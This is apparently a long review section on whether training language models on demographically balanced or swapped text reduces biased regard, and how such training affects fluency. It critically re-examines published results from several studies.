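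Other possible forms draw on ideas about reducing prejudice in people. A counter-stereotypical example describes someone who defies a stereotype, such as a male nurse who is good at the job. A positive-contact example shows members of different groups cooperating, such as colleagues working on a difficult project. The wording needs care, because a sentence that praises a woman for being logical "unlike most women" repeats the stereotype it is meant to counter.

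In the 60/30 example, adding 100 non-negative sentences about A gives 60 negative sentences in 200, or 30 per cent, which matches B. In general, if a group has *N* sentences with a negative share *p*, bringing the share down to *q* takes

*N* × (*p*/*q* − 1)

non-negative sentences. The cost rises quickly for large gaps. If B's share were 10 per cent instead of 30, matching it would take 500 new sentences.

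The additions also double the number of sentences about A, so the topic itself may become associated with A. If the new sentences share a recognisable style, the model may associate the favourable descriptions with the style instead of the group. Writing about both groups in the same style reduces this risk.

Deleting text takes less work than adding it. Removing 43 of the negative sentences about A would leave 17 in 57, also about 30 per cent. But if a model has already learned the association, deletion adds no examples that contradict it.

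### Which result deserves the name "balanced"

Two-sided swapping gives each group a negative share of 45 per cent, and adding new sentences about A gives each group a negative share of 30 per cent. Both methods meet the definition of balanced content because the mix is the same for each group.

The argument for 45 per cent is that swapping gives both groups identical descriptions, and therefore the same stereotypes, whereas equal shares alone can hide different ones. The developer also does not have to decide how negative the text should be, because 45 per cent was already the average over the original 200 sentences. The objection is that B's portrayal gets worse although nothing was wrong with it, which is a form of levelling down.

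Adding text avoids that harm and lowers the overall negative share to 30 per cent. However, it keeps the original sentences about A, including any stereotypes they contain. The developer must also choose a target share. B's share is convenient, but the text may describe B too harshly or too favourably, and a developer could equally well aim for 20 per cent.

The two methods work better together. After two-sided swapping, the developer can write 100 non-negative sentences and add a version of each for A and for B. Both groups then have identical descriptions, with 90 negative sentences out of 300 (30 per cent). This takes no more writing than adding 100 sentences about A alone. However, 60 of the 90 negative sentences about B began as descriptions of A. The developer should remove any that contain crude stereotypes before swapping, so that they don't spread to B.

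### Why balanced data may not produce a balanced model

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned on 18.7 million tokens, orders of magnitude fewer than such models are pretrained on, and suggest that this may be too little to override the associations the models had already learned. Too much new text can bias a model in the opposite direction.

The direction of the swaps also matters. Rewriting men as women adds female engineers to the data but no male nurses, so it can weaken the link between men and engineering without weakening the link between women and nursing. Görge and colleagues give this as one reason their models overcorrected, producing more women even in occupations already stereotyped as female.

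A small model trained to imitate a larger one can pick up the larger model's old associations even when the training text is balanced. Gupta and colleagues trained a small model on both text and a larger model's predictions, so they combined the larger model's predictions for each sentence with those for the swapped version. One way was to take the higher of the two probabilities for each possible next token and rescale the results.

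Swapping also misses indirect cues, such as first names that are not in the dictionary. Suppose that half of the sentences about each group in the 60/30 example identify it only by such a name, and that these sentences have the same negative shares as the rest. Two-sided swapping brings the negative share to 45 per cent for both groups in sentences with explicit group words, but the sentences with names stay at 60 per cent for A and 30 per cent for B. A test with prompts such as "the woman" could then show no gap, while users who type names would still encounter a 30-point gap.

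Unnatural text can limit the effect of augmentation in a similar way. If the balanced examples contain mismatched pronouns or phrases like "Spinster and Mistresses", the model may learn the new associations only for text with those oddities. Tokpo and Calders warn in the FairFlow paper that counterfactual augmentation does not guarantee fairness.

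## Does training on balanced text reduce biased regard?

Training on balanced text changes what a model writes, but there is little evidence that it narrows the gap in regard between groups. Most studies measure something else, such as how often the output mentions women and men, the probability the model assigns to a biased sentence, or which of two sentences it scores higher. A model could do well on all of these measures and still describe one group less favourably than another.

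Gupta and colleagues trained small versions of GPT-2 on text with swapped copies. They measured gender balance in their main experiment and regard in a smaller one on race.

### Gender balance in a smaller GPT-2

Both experiments used distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns from a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, and the student had six. At each position in the training text, the student minimises

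−log P_student(next token) + KL(P_student ‖ P_teacher)

The first term is large when the student gives a low probability to the token that came next. The second is large when the student's predictions differ from the teacher's. Bias can enter through either term, because the text and the teacher may each link engineers with men.

Gupta and colleagues corrected the text by adding swapped copies, and corrected the teacher by combining its predictions for each sentence with its predictions for the swapped version. They tested each correction alone and both together. As a control, they trained a student on the same text without either correction.

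The test used 10,195 sentence openings about occupations from *BOLD*, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". A program labelled each continuation male, female or neutral according to its most strongly gendered word. For each of 18 groups of occupations, with *m* male and *f* female texts, the score is

equitability = the smaller of *m*/*f* and *f*/*m*

A score of 1 means that both genders appear equally often, and 0.5 means that one appears twice as often as the other.

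| Model | Average equitability | Lowest occupation group |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher (GPT-2 small) | 0.561 | 0.311 |
| Student, no correction | 0.492 | 0.237 |
| Student, adjusted teacher predictions | 0.565 | 0.313 |
| Student, swapped copies | 0.748 | 0.497 |
| Student, both corrections | 0.901 | 0.713 |
| Public six-layer GPT-2 | 0.508 | 0.199 |
| The same, fine-tuned on original and swapped text | 0.869 | 0.632 |
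| Six-layer GPT-2 with a mitigation trigger | 0.590 | 0.282 |

In the uncorrected student's output, the less common gender appeared about once for every two appearances of the other. With both the swapped copies and the adjusted teacher, it appeared nine times for every ten. Most of the improvement came from the swapped copies. Adjusting the teacher helped much more in combination with them than alone, probably because a student with only one correction still learns the bias from the uncorrected source.

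When Gupta and colleagues used the 12-layer GPT-2 as both teacher and student, ordinary fine-tuning on original and swapped text raised equitability from 0.561 to 0.899, slightly more than the 0.884 reached by the more elaborate method, which combined the two corrections. Adjusting the teacher's predictions alone lowered equitability to 0.489.

A trigger that Sheng and colleagues had published reached 0.839 on the 12-layer model, but the one Gupta and colleagues found in a new search for the six-layer model ("genomes genomes Parables Nutrition Nutrition Mathematics") reached only 0.590. Gupta and colleagues suggest that a trigger fitted to a small set of chosen sentences may not work on more varied prompts. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages triggers, since the search used prompts about "the man" and "the woman" and the test used prompts about occupations.

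Equitability measures which gender the text mentions, and swapping changes exactly the words that indicate gender. Equitability does not measure regard, so a model could write about female and male nurses equally often, call the women careless and the men skilled, and still score 1. Because the score pools whole groups of occupations, a model could also balance female nurses against male surgeons without weakening either stereotype.

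### Regard across four racial groups

For the race experiment, Gupta and colleagues swapped names and other words that signal one of four American groups. They had the models continue *BOLD* openings about people from those groups and scored the texts with the 2019 regard classifier. For each group, they divided the share of positive texts by the share of negative texts. A fair model would have the same ratio for all four groups.

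Gupta and colleagues summarise the spread of the four ratios in a figure they call the variance. It fell from 0.258 for the uncorrected student to 0.231 with swapped copies and 0.222 with both corrections. They describe this as promising but not substantial, and the detailed figures are less encouraging.

| Group | Positive / negative, no correction | Ratio | Positive / negative, both corrections | Ratio |
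|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian American | 37% / 22% | 1.65 | 32% / 23% | 1.40 |
| European American | 35% / 25% | 1.36 | 30% / 26% | 1.15 |
| African American | 33% / 27% | 1.22 | 29% / 28% | 1.06 |
| Hispanic and Latino American | 31% / 29% | 1.05 | 27% / 31% | 0.87 |

(In the original table, the row with the lowest spread has the same label as the row for adjusted predictions alone. Its position and the accompanying discussion suggest that it belongs to the combined method.)

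The variance recalculated from the four ratios is 0.065 for the uncorrected student and 0.049 for the corrected one. Their square roots are 0.256 and 0.222, so the published figures are evidently standard deviations.

A more serious problem is that the standard deviation falls when every ratio falls by the same percentage, even though the relative differences between groups stay the same. That is close to what happened. The average ratio fell from 1.32 to 1.12, but the standard deviation divided by the average barely changed, from 0.194 to 0.198. The ratio for Asian Americans was 1.58 times the ratio for Hispanic and Latino Americans before the corrections and 1.61 times afterwards.

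The gap in average regard (the positive share minus the negative share) between the best- and worst-treated groups also showed no clear improvement. It was 0.13 in both models, though rounding in the published shares could hide a change of up to about 0.04.

Average regard fell by 0.05 or 0.06 for all four groups. The share of positive texts fell, the neutral share rose by most of that amount, and the negative share rose by one or two percentage points. Each correction on its own also lowered regard for every group, so the drop is not due to only one of them.

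The published measure also gives a questionable result for the public six-layer GPT-2. The model's standard deviation was 0.318, the highest in the table, so by this measure it would be the least fair. But it had the highest average regard for three of the four groups and nearly the highest for the fourth, and the gap between its best- and worst-treated groups was 0.11, the smallest of any model tested.

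This experiment is a weak test of balanced text in general. The student model was tiny, the name swaps were crude, and the race results have no margins of error. Gupta and colleagues note that names signal race poorly compared with how gendered words signal gender, and that their program may have swapped words in text about other countries, where American racial groups make little sense. The swaps also covered the whole training text instead of concentrating on topics where the model treated the groups differently, so better-targeted examples might still narrow the gap.

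### Levelling down

The race experiment shows that a fairness score can improve while every group is worse off. In strict levelling down, the gap does close, but only because the model treats the better-treated group worse.

Balanced text can cause levelling down even when the training works perfectly, because two-sided swapping gives the better-treated group some of the other group's negative descriptions.

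Lower average regard for the better-treated group may be acceptable if the original text was too kind to that group. For example, if a model calls nearly everyone from a rich country brilliant, that bias is worth removing, and the group's average regard will fall as a result. The drop is harder to defend when the lost descriptions were accurate or the text merely becomes more hostile, but a gap score cannot be used to tell these cases from the first.

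The positive, neutral and negative shares for each group are more informative than the spread in the ratios. If the shares improve for the worse-treated group and don't worsen for any other, the training has helped. A smaller spread means very little if the shares for all groups move together, as they did in the race experiment.

### Regard in Llama 3.1

Raj and colleagues report regard for each group on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, but only for instructions added to the prompt. An instruction based on techniques for reducing human prejudice roughly halved negative regard overall. In a second version, the model wrote a continuation and then revised it using the same techniques.

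The table shows the percentage of negative texts in contexts about respect, with 500 texts per group and condition.

| Group | No instruction | Instruction before writing | Instruction to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 34.2 | 1.0 | 8.0 |
| White | 11.8 | 9.0 | 12.8 |
| Gay | 34.2 | 2.6 | 16.2 |
| Straight | 36.0 | 17.6 | 18.4 |
| Woman | 3.4 | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| Man | 6.0 | 6.8 | 13.0 |
| Average gap within the three pairs | 8.9 | 9.0 | 3.3 |

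The instruction given before writing cut the overall share of negative text in these contexts from 20.9 to 6.6 per cent, but the average gap between groups did not shrink. The gap between Black and White people reversed, from 22.4 points against Black people to 8.0 points against White people, and a new 15-point gap appeared between straight and gay people. The instruction evidently most affected text about groups that the model recognised as frequent targets of prejudice.

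Revision narrowed the average gap, mainly because text about Black people became far less negative. But text about women and men became more negative, and the gap between them did not narrow. In contexts about work, the share of negative texts rose from 0.5 per cent in the original texts to 4.5 per cent with the instruction and 7.5 per cent with revision.

Raj and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on examples of these techniques, but left out the fine-tuned model's regard results because the available texts came from an earlier training set-up. Even complete results would be an imperfect test of balanced text, because the training examples do not give every group the same mix of descriptions. Instead, they pair a biased statement with a worked correction, often featuring an admirable person who defies the stereotype.

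Other tests suggest that this training did little on its own. On CrowS-Pairs, where 50 is ideal, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 65.2 to 64.2. On StereoSet, which likewise counts how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype, it fell from 58.3 to 56.9. The larger Llama-3.3-70B got slightly worse on both, rising from 66.1 to 67.0 on CrowS-Pairs and from 60.0 to 60.7 on StereoSet.

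A judge model also rated 50 open-ended completions for stereotyping, demeaning language and unfair generalisation, on a combined scale from 0 to 6. The average fell from 0.96 to 0.76 after training. With so few completions, this difference could easily be chance.

### How probable a model finds a biased sentence

Zhao and colleagues tested their two kinds of augmentation on DialoGPT by measuring its perplexity on existing text rather than analyzing text it generated. They took comments from Reddit, changed only the group mentioned, and compared the perplexity of each version. Lower perplexity means the sentence is more predictable to the model. For the claim that a group is "more likely to commit violent crimes", perplexity was 29 for Asians, 129 for Latinos, 160 for Blacks and 197 for Whites.

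A single sentence can mislead, and another example put the groups in a different order. Zhao and colleagues therefore compared the groups over 150 to 320 test sentences for each type of bias. Their main measure is

F = variation between the groups' averages / variation within the groups

They also compared the groups two at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting *t*-values. For a single pair, a *t*-value above about 2 means the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

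| Type of bias | No training: F / *t* | Groups swapped: F / *t* | Descriptions swapped: F / *t* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 1.65 / 1.71 | 0.35 / 1.25 | 0.31 / 1.05 |
| Religion | 1.91 / 2.54 | 0.94 / 1.04 | 2.97 / 1.45 |
| Age | 0.82 / 1.07 | 0.46 / 1.47 | 1.31 / 1.24 |
| Gender | 2.46 / 2.47 | 1.19 / 1.96 | 0.41 / 0.93 |
| Sexual orientation | 1.91 / 1.27 | 1.15 / 1.79 | 0.46 / 1.25 |

Swapping the groups lowered F for all five types of bias, but the average *t*-value rose for age and sexual orientation. Swapping the descriptions worked well for race and gender but raised F for religion and age. None of the original F values was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, so they provide little evidence that there was bias to remove. The *t*-values give better evidence of an initial bias for religion and gender, and both kinds of augmentation lowered those values.

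Zhao and colleagues also tried changing the training loss instead of the data. One version penalised the model for giving different group words different probabilities in the same sentence. Another made the model's internal representations of the groups equally similar to those of negative words. Neither was consistently better than augmentation. The second nearly eliminated the gender difference on the F measure (0.02), but raised the average *t*-value for sexual orientation from 1.27 to 3.03.

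A model passes the equal-perplexity test if it is equally likely to call every group criminal, so training could equalise perplexity by making hostile sentences about some groups more probable. This is a realistic concern because Zhao and colleagues selected Reddit comments that were likely to be biased, and swapping the groups then gave the model each comment about every group. A developer using this method would need to check whether hostile sentences had become more probable overall.

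### Which of two sentences a model prefers

Many recent studies use StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, in which the model compares ready-made sentences. Parihar and colleagues used them to compare plain gender swaps with swaps that a larger model rephrased with added context. GPT-2's StereoSet score for gender fell from 63.2 to 57.3 with plain swaps and to 56.1 with added context. BERT's score fell from 60.0 to 58.6 and 57.8, respectively. Most of the improvement in GPT-2 therefore came from swapping, and the added context contributed about one point.

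GPT-2 had little room to improve on CrowS-Pairs. Parihar and colleagues report that the two methods moved its score from 51.5 to 50.0 and 50.8. These changes are too small to be given much weight.

Parihar and colleagues also counted the male and female words among GPT-2's 20 most probable gendered next words. The most common split was 7 male and 13 female for the original model, and 8 male and 12 female after either kind of augmentation. The change was small. This test is closer to open-ended generation than a test that uses a choice between sentences.

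*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect from training four models on StereoSet sentences that contradict stereotypes. The paper calls this counterfactual data augmentation, but the training text leans against the stereotypes and is not balanced. The table gives scores before and after training, and the ideal for every score is 50.

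| Model | StereoSet, overall | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | CrowS-Pairs, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 62.7 → 54.3 | 59.2 → 59.5 | 62.4 → 50.3 | 72.4 → 65.7 |
| GPT-2 large | 64.3 → 52.6 | 59.2 → 59.9 | 62.2 → 58.5 | 71.4 → 71.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 65.2 → 47.6 | 63.0 → 58.8 | 54.7 → 54.1 | 69.5 → 71.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67.7 → 55.2 | 60.3 → 40.1 | 59.1 → 55.4 | 74.3 → 51.4 |

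All four models improved greatly on StereoSet, but the test sentences came from the same collection as the training sentences. On CrowS-Pairs, eight of the 12 scores moved closer to the ideal of 50, three moved further away and one stayed the same. One of the eight, Llama-3-8B's gender score, ended only slightly closer, because it went from about ten points above 50 to about ten points below it.

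Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on equal numbers of stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences. The score approached 50 but rarely fell below it, and bias fell less than with their other methods. This is roughly what one would expect if the model simply averaged the old and new text. Training the model to prefer the counter-stereotyped sentence in each pair could instead reverse the bias, because the score kept falling as training continued.

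Their own method, BiasUnlearn, deals with this by measuring bias during training. It lowers the probability of stereotyped sentences and raises that of counter-stereotyped ones, then swaps the two sets for any type of bias whose score falls below 50. The four models finished between 49.9 and 51.7 on StereoSet. A developer could do the same for regard by measuring the gap at intervals and changing the mix of new text when the gap reverses.

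### What fine-tuning does without balanced text

Fine-tuning on any text can shift a model's scores, so Görge and colleagues trained a control copy of each model on ordinary sentences that mention gender. They trained other copies on a similar amount of text with gender swaps, from which they had also removed strongly stereotyped sentences. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | RedditBias (ideal 0) | BBQ (ideal 0) |
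|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1 | −4.75 | 0.112 |
| Ordinary sentences | 60.3 | −1.16 | 0.016 |
| Plain swaps | 63.1 | −1.41 | 0.056 |
| Swaps checked by a language model | 62.5 | −1.55 | 0.077 |

RedditBias compares the probabilities the model assigns to comments about different groups, and the BBQ column covers questions that do not contain enough information to answer. Both kinds of swapping seem to help on all three tests compared with the original model, but they do worse on all three than the copy trained on ordinary sentences. On a fourth test, HONEST, which looks for hurtful completions, the swapped text had a very slight advantage.

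The differences on CrowS-Pairs are small. The published scores are all multiples of 1/320, which implies a test of 320 pairs, so the copy trained on ordinary sentences and the one trained on checked swaps differ by only seven pairs. The result removes most of the apparent evidence that balanced text is better than ordinary text, though it does not establish that balanced text is worse. It also casts doubt on other studies that lack a control trained on ordinary text. Parihar and colleagues compare their models with the original and with plain swapping, and Liu and colleagues report no such control. Gupta and colleagues included one for the six-layer student, which makes their large gain in gender balance more convincing.

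Görge and colleagues also found an effect that ordinary fine-tuning did not produce. They had each model complete sentences such as "The nurse is a" 100 times each, covering 20 occupations, half stereotypically female and half stereotypically male. They report how far the gendered words in the completions were from an even split and in which direction, which can be converted into the female share of those words.

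| Model | Training text | Stereotypically female jobs | Stereotypically male jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Ordinary sentences | 85% | 29% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Plain swaps | 98% | 85% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Checked swaps | 95% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | None | 73% | 25% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Ordinary sentences | 72% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Plain swaps | 88% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Checked swaps | 87% | 51% |
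| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 71% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary sentences | 60% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Plain swaps | 85% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Checked swaps | 74% | 47% |

In all three models, training on swapped sentences raised the female share for stereotypically male jobs far above the level reached with ordinary sentences. With checked swaps, the two Llama models came close to an even split for those jobs. The same training pushed stereotypically female jobs further from balance, because the program had mostly rewritten men as women. The overcorrection was worst in the smallest model, which, after training on plain swaps, wrote mostly about women regardless of the job.

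The gap in female share between stereotypically female and stereotypically male jobs also shrank. In Llama-3.1-8B it was 50 points originally, 40 after training on ordinary sentences, 27 with checked swaps and 21 with plain swaps. In the fine-tuned versions of OLMo 3, the share of women rose but the ranking of jobs hardly changed. Part of the narrowing in the smallest model is a ceiling effect, since a share of 98 per cent has almost no room to rise. A ceiling effect does not explain the narrowing in Llama-3.1-8B with checked swaps, where the female share rose by 3 points for stereotypically female jobs and by 26 points for stereotypically male ones. In that model, the swapped text appears to have weakened the association between job and gender.

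## Effects on fluency and general ability

Training that weakens a model's association between jobs and gender can also weaken its language ability. Developers therefore need to check whether the retrained model still writes well and retains its earlier knowledge. They usually do this by measuring perplexity.

### Perplexity

For a text of *m* tokens, *x*₁ to *x*ₘ, a model's perplexity is

perplexity = exp(−(1/*m*) × [log P(*x*₁) + log P(*x*₂ | *x*₁) + … + log P(*x*ₘ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ₋₁)])

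Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. The product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. A model that chose evenly among four tokens at each step would have the same perplexity. If the last probability were 1/64, the perplexity would be 8, so a single unlikely token can double the perplexity of a short text.

Two perplexities are comparable only if they are computed on the same text, with the same tokenization and the same amount of preceding context. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, fed their test text to GPT-2 in overlapping segments of 1,024 tokens, its maximum input length.

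### Three tests called "fluency"

Held-out perplexity measures how well the trained model predicts human-written text that was not in the training data. A model that predicts such text well may still write badly.

Held-out perplexity can also worsen because the training succeeded in reducing bias. Suppose that after certain openings, the next word in the test text is "she" 90% of the time and "he" 10% of the time. A model that has learned this pattern has a perplexity of 1.38 on those words. A model that gives each word a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, although its sentences are just as fluent.

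Generated-text perplexity measures how well a second model, usually a larger one, predicts text written by the trained model. A low score means the text is predictable, not necessarily good. After "dance, murder, dance, murder", almost any language model will assign a high probability to "dance", so text stuck in a loop can score better than a sensible sentence with a rare word. The second model also has biases. If it associates carpenters with men, it will score a fluent sentence about a female carpenter as less predictable.

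The choice of prompts also determines what kind of writing a fluency test covers. Esiobu and colleagues used Wikipedia passages as prompts and scored the generated text with a version of GPT-3. This tests general writing, whereas prompts such as "The woman was known for" test only the kind of sentence that the training tried to change.

Human raters can spot repetition and nonsense, but they are expensive, so studies have them rate only a few texts. Their answers also depend heavily on the question asked, as the two studies below of text generated with triggers show.

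### Conflicting results on GPT-2

Gupta and colleagues used all three tests on the models they had trained for gender balance. They measured held-out perplexity on Wikipedia articles and scored the generated text with the large version of GPT-2. Lower scores are better, and the ± figures show the spread over five evaluation runs.

| Model | Held-out perplexity | Generated-text perplexity |
|---|---|---|
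| GPT-2 small, original | 25.2 | 54.0 ± 14.2 |
| The same, swapped copies and adjusted teacher | 27.6 | 57.2 ± 5.4 |
| The same, plain fine-tuning on original and swapped text | 28.6 | 54.6 ± 0.1 |
| The same, with a mitigation trigger | not given | 71.4 ± 0.9 |
| Public six-layer GPT-2 | 39.3 | 122.9 ± 1.6 |
| The same, plain fine-tuning on original and swapped text | 41.6 | 521 ± 176 |
| Six-layer student, no correction | 40.9 | 80.6 ± 1.3 |
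| Six-layer student, swapped copies | 40.9 | 92.4 ± 0.7 |
| Six-layer student, both corrections | 41.7 | 85.4 ± 0.2 |

Plain fine-tuning raised held-out perplexity by 13 per cent for GPT-2 small and 6 per cent for the public six-layer model. The perplexity of generated text, however, was unchanged for GPT-2 small and more than quadrupled for the six-layer model. The two measures can rank models differently even without debiasing. The public six-layer model predicts Wikipedia slightly better than the uncorrected student does, but the text it generates has a much higher perplexity.

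The figure of 521 probably exaggerates the damage. Gupta and colleagues averaged the perplexities of 18 groups of occupations and found that a very high value in one group could cause the large spreads. If 17 groups had stayed at 123, a single group at about 7,300 would have raised the average to 521. Averaging the logarithms instead, which limits the influence of extreme values, would have given about 154. Gupta and colleagues call generated-text perplexity a noisy measure at best and trust held-out perplexity more.

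On held-out text, their main method raised the perplexity of GPT-2 small from 25.2 to 27.6, which means the typical probability the model assigned to the correct next token fell from 4.0 to 3.6 per cent. Lost gender patterns can explain only a little of this. If words like "she" and "he" in the earlier example made up 1 per cent of the test text, balancing them would raise perplexity only to about 25.3. They would have to make up a quarter of the text to account for the whole rise.

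Further training of any kind may account for much of the rest, but the study has no version of GPT-2 small trained further on ordinary text alone. It does have one for the six-layer student, and adding swapped copies of the training text raised that model's held-out perplexity only from 40.88 to 40.93. The perplexity of the student's own text, as measured by GPT-2 large, rose by 15 per cent. The student's writing may be slightly worse, or the balanced text may be less like the text GPT-2 large was trained on.

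Four volunteers rated texts generated from 300 prompts on a scale from 1 (very poor) to 6 (excellent). The original GPT-2 small averaged 3.01, where 3 meant a text most likely not written by a person and only partly fitting the prompt. The debiased model averaged 2.71. With 300 texts from each model, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference is about 0.13 to 0.47 points. The interval should be somewhat wider because Gupta and colleagues excluded texts on which no two raters agreed, but the difference would exceed chance even if they had excluded half the texts. They describe the two models' texts as similar in quality, which is fair for a drop of this size, though the drop is probably real. Generated-text perplexity could not have revealed this drop, because the original model's score varied by 14 points between runs.

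The main problem in the same study's race experiment was that regard fell for every group, and none of these tests would have exposed it. The student's perplexity rose only from 40.9 to 41.5 on held-out text and from 94 to 95 on the text it generated.

### Is trigger-led text any good?

The same volunteers gave the text that GPT-2 small wrote after a mitigation trigger an average rating of 1.12, close to the bottom of the scale. They also ranked the three texts for each prompt from 1 (worst) to 3 (best), and Gupta and colleagues report the same figures, 1.12 ± 0.41, for the trigger's rank and its rating. One of them may be a copying error. The rating is more doubtful, and the rank is probably right, because three ranks must add up to 6 and the published average ranks (2.55, 2.34 and 1.12) add up to 6.01. An average rank of 1.12 still means that the trigger-led text came last for at least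 88 per cent of the prompts.

Two years earlier, raters employed by Sheng and colleagues had found text generated with a trigger about as grammatical as text generated without one. They scored 1,200 texts, 50 for each group and condition. Text without a trigger averaged 4.8 or 4.9 out of 5, depending on the group, and text with a mitigation trigger averaged 4.9 or 5.0. Text with a trigger that made GPT-2 generate insults about a group still averaged 4.7 or higher.

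The two studies differed in almost every detail that could affect the answer.

| | Sheng and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Five short openings, such as "The man was regarded as" | Wikipedia openings about occupations |
| Longest text | 40 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Question | How many grammatical errors are there? | Is it grammatical and coherent, does it fit the prompt, and could a person have written it? |
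| Scale | 1 to 5 | 1 to 6 |
| No trigger | 4.8 to 4.9 | 3.01 |
| Mitigation trigger | 4.9 to 5.0 | 1.12 |

Sheng and colleagues told their raters that a text need not make sense to be grammatical. Their guidelines gave full marks to a sentence about someone's "colorless green ideas", a linguist's example of grammatical nonsense. A text that described a person as "a guide, an architect, a guide, and an explorer" scored 4.7. The guidelines of Gupta and colleagues used a similarly repetitive sentence as an example of poor writing, worth 2 points out of 6. The two sets of raters could therefore have scored the same text differently while both following their guidelines correctly.

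The prompts probably mattered as well. Sheng and colleagues searched for their triggers using short openings like those they later tested, and short texts offer fewer chances for errors. On the Wikipedia openings, GPT-2 sometimes continued the trigger and ignored the prompt, a failure that grammar scores would not reflect. Nearly all the texts also scored close to full marks for grammar, so the scores had almost no room to rise and were unlikely to separate one kind of text from another.

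Any loss of fluency from a trigger ends when the developer removes the trigger, but a loss caused by fine-tuning stays in the model.

### Why fine-tuning costs ability

Ordinary fine-tuning computes the loss only on the new text. A model stores its grammar, facts and associations in the same parameters, so a change that improves its predictions on the new text can worsen its predictions on other text. In *Debiasing Pre-Trained Language Models via Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Gira, Zhang and Lee (2022) describe this danger as catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old knowledge while it trains on new information.

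Training on text meant to reduce bias further harms a model's fluency and general ability in two ways. The text is narrow, covering a few topics or following a few sentence patterns, and developers often repeat it many times. Text made by swapping demographic terms also contains errors, which the model learns along with the balance between groups.

Parihar and colleagues, who fine-tuned on news commentary, measured the damage to the model's language ability with StereoSet's language-modelling score, the percentage of test items for which the model rates a meaningful ending as more likely than a meaningless one. A model choosing at random would score about 50.

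| Model | Original | Plain gender swaps | Swaps rephrased with added context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 75.3 |
| BERT | 79.9 | 68.4 | 78.7 |

When fine-tuned on text made by plain swapping, GPT-2 lost more than a quarter of its margin over chance and BERT lost more than a third. With the rephrased text, which also reduced bias slightly more, GPT-2 lost 8 per cent of its margin and BERT 4 per cent. Parihar and colleagues' explanation is that plain swapping produces text unlike the pretraining text, so fine-tuning on it shifts the model's general predictions about which words go together.

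That explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not include a copy of either model trained on the news commentary without swaps, so some of the loss may come from the commentary itself. Bias scores also settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the text, compared with the three passes Gupta and colleagues made, and training for that long gives a model plenty of opportunity to forget.

Language-modelling scores are hard to compare between studies. Gira and colleagues report 93.3 for the original GPT-2 on StereoSet's gender items, while Parihar and colleagues report 77.5 for what should be the same model. The two studies must have scored the items differently, so only comparisons within each study are meaningful.

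### Ways to limit the loss

The simplest remedy is to mix ordinary text into the training data, so that the loss also reflects what the developer wants to preserve. Two-sided swapping does this automatically because it keeps the originals. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, about 78 per cent of the sequences gained a swapped copy, so the originals made up 56 per cent of the total. GPT-2 small's held-out perplexity still rose from 25.2 to 28.6 after plain fine-tuning on that mixture.

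A penalty for departing from the original model helped more. In distillation, one term pulls the student's predictions towards the teacher's. When the original GPT-2 small is the teacher and a copy of it is the student, that term acts as such a penalty. Gupta and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on the same mixture with and without the penalty. Held-out perplexity rose to 26.6 with it and to 28.6 without it, so the penalty prevented more than half of the increase.

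The penalty also preserves the original model's bias. Equitability, the score for gender balance, reached 0.82 with the penalty and 0.90 without it. Also adjusting the teacher's predictions recovered most of that difference, but perplexity rose to 27.6, so developers who use this remedy have to trade some fluency for better balance.

Another way to limit forgetting is to freeze most of the model. Gira and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 3,680 sentences chosen to balance stereotyped and counter-stereotyped content, and varied how many of its parameters could change. With 0.66 per cent of them trainable, the overall language-modelling score rose from 91.1 to 92.3. Training every parameter gave 91.2, and training about a third of them gave the lowest score, 90.2. Because even full training caused hardly any forgetting, these results are weak evidence that freezing prevents it. Gira and colleagues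 suggest that the scores rose because their training sentences resembled the test items more than GPT-2's original training text did. If so, the increase does not show that the model improved at language in general.

To remove text that might do damage, Parihar and colleagues tried discarding the most uncertain 20, 30 and 40 per cent of their rephrased sentences. Discarding 30 per cent best preserved the language-modelling score. They attribute this to the 20 per cent threshold keeping too many confusing sentences and the 40 per cent threshold removing useful variety. They did not report a run without filtering, so the benefit could come mostly from the rephrasing. They also chose the threshold by its results on the same tests they reported, which tends to make the method look better than it is.

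### Reasoning in newer models

Newer models can do much more than write grammatically, and training could damage those other abilities too. Raj and colleagues fine-tuned three newer models on worked corrections of biased statements, then tested their reasoning with multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. Average accuracy after training was 76.3 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, 91.7 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B and 90.0 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. They report that training did not lower accuracy for any of the three.

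The training was light and combined two of the remedies. Each run sampled 500 corrections and 100 ordinary instructions, set aside a fifth of these 600 examples, and made three passes through the remaining 480. It trained only a small set of added parameters, called an adapter, and left the original ones unchanged. Every run included ordinary instructions, so their contribution is unknown.

Raj and colleagues also varied the adapter's settings and found that the smallest adapter, which trains the fewest parameters, did not keep accuracy highest. On Qwen3.5-27B it had the lowest average accuracy (91.4 per cent) and the largest adapter had the highest (94.4). The same was true of Llama-3.3-70B, at 89.6 and 91.1 per cent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the five settings differed by less than two points, and the best was neither the smallest nor the largest. All the adapters were small compared with the models,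 so the results do not show what would happen if every parameter changed.

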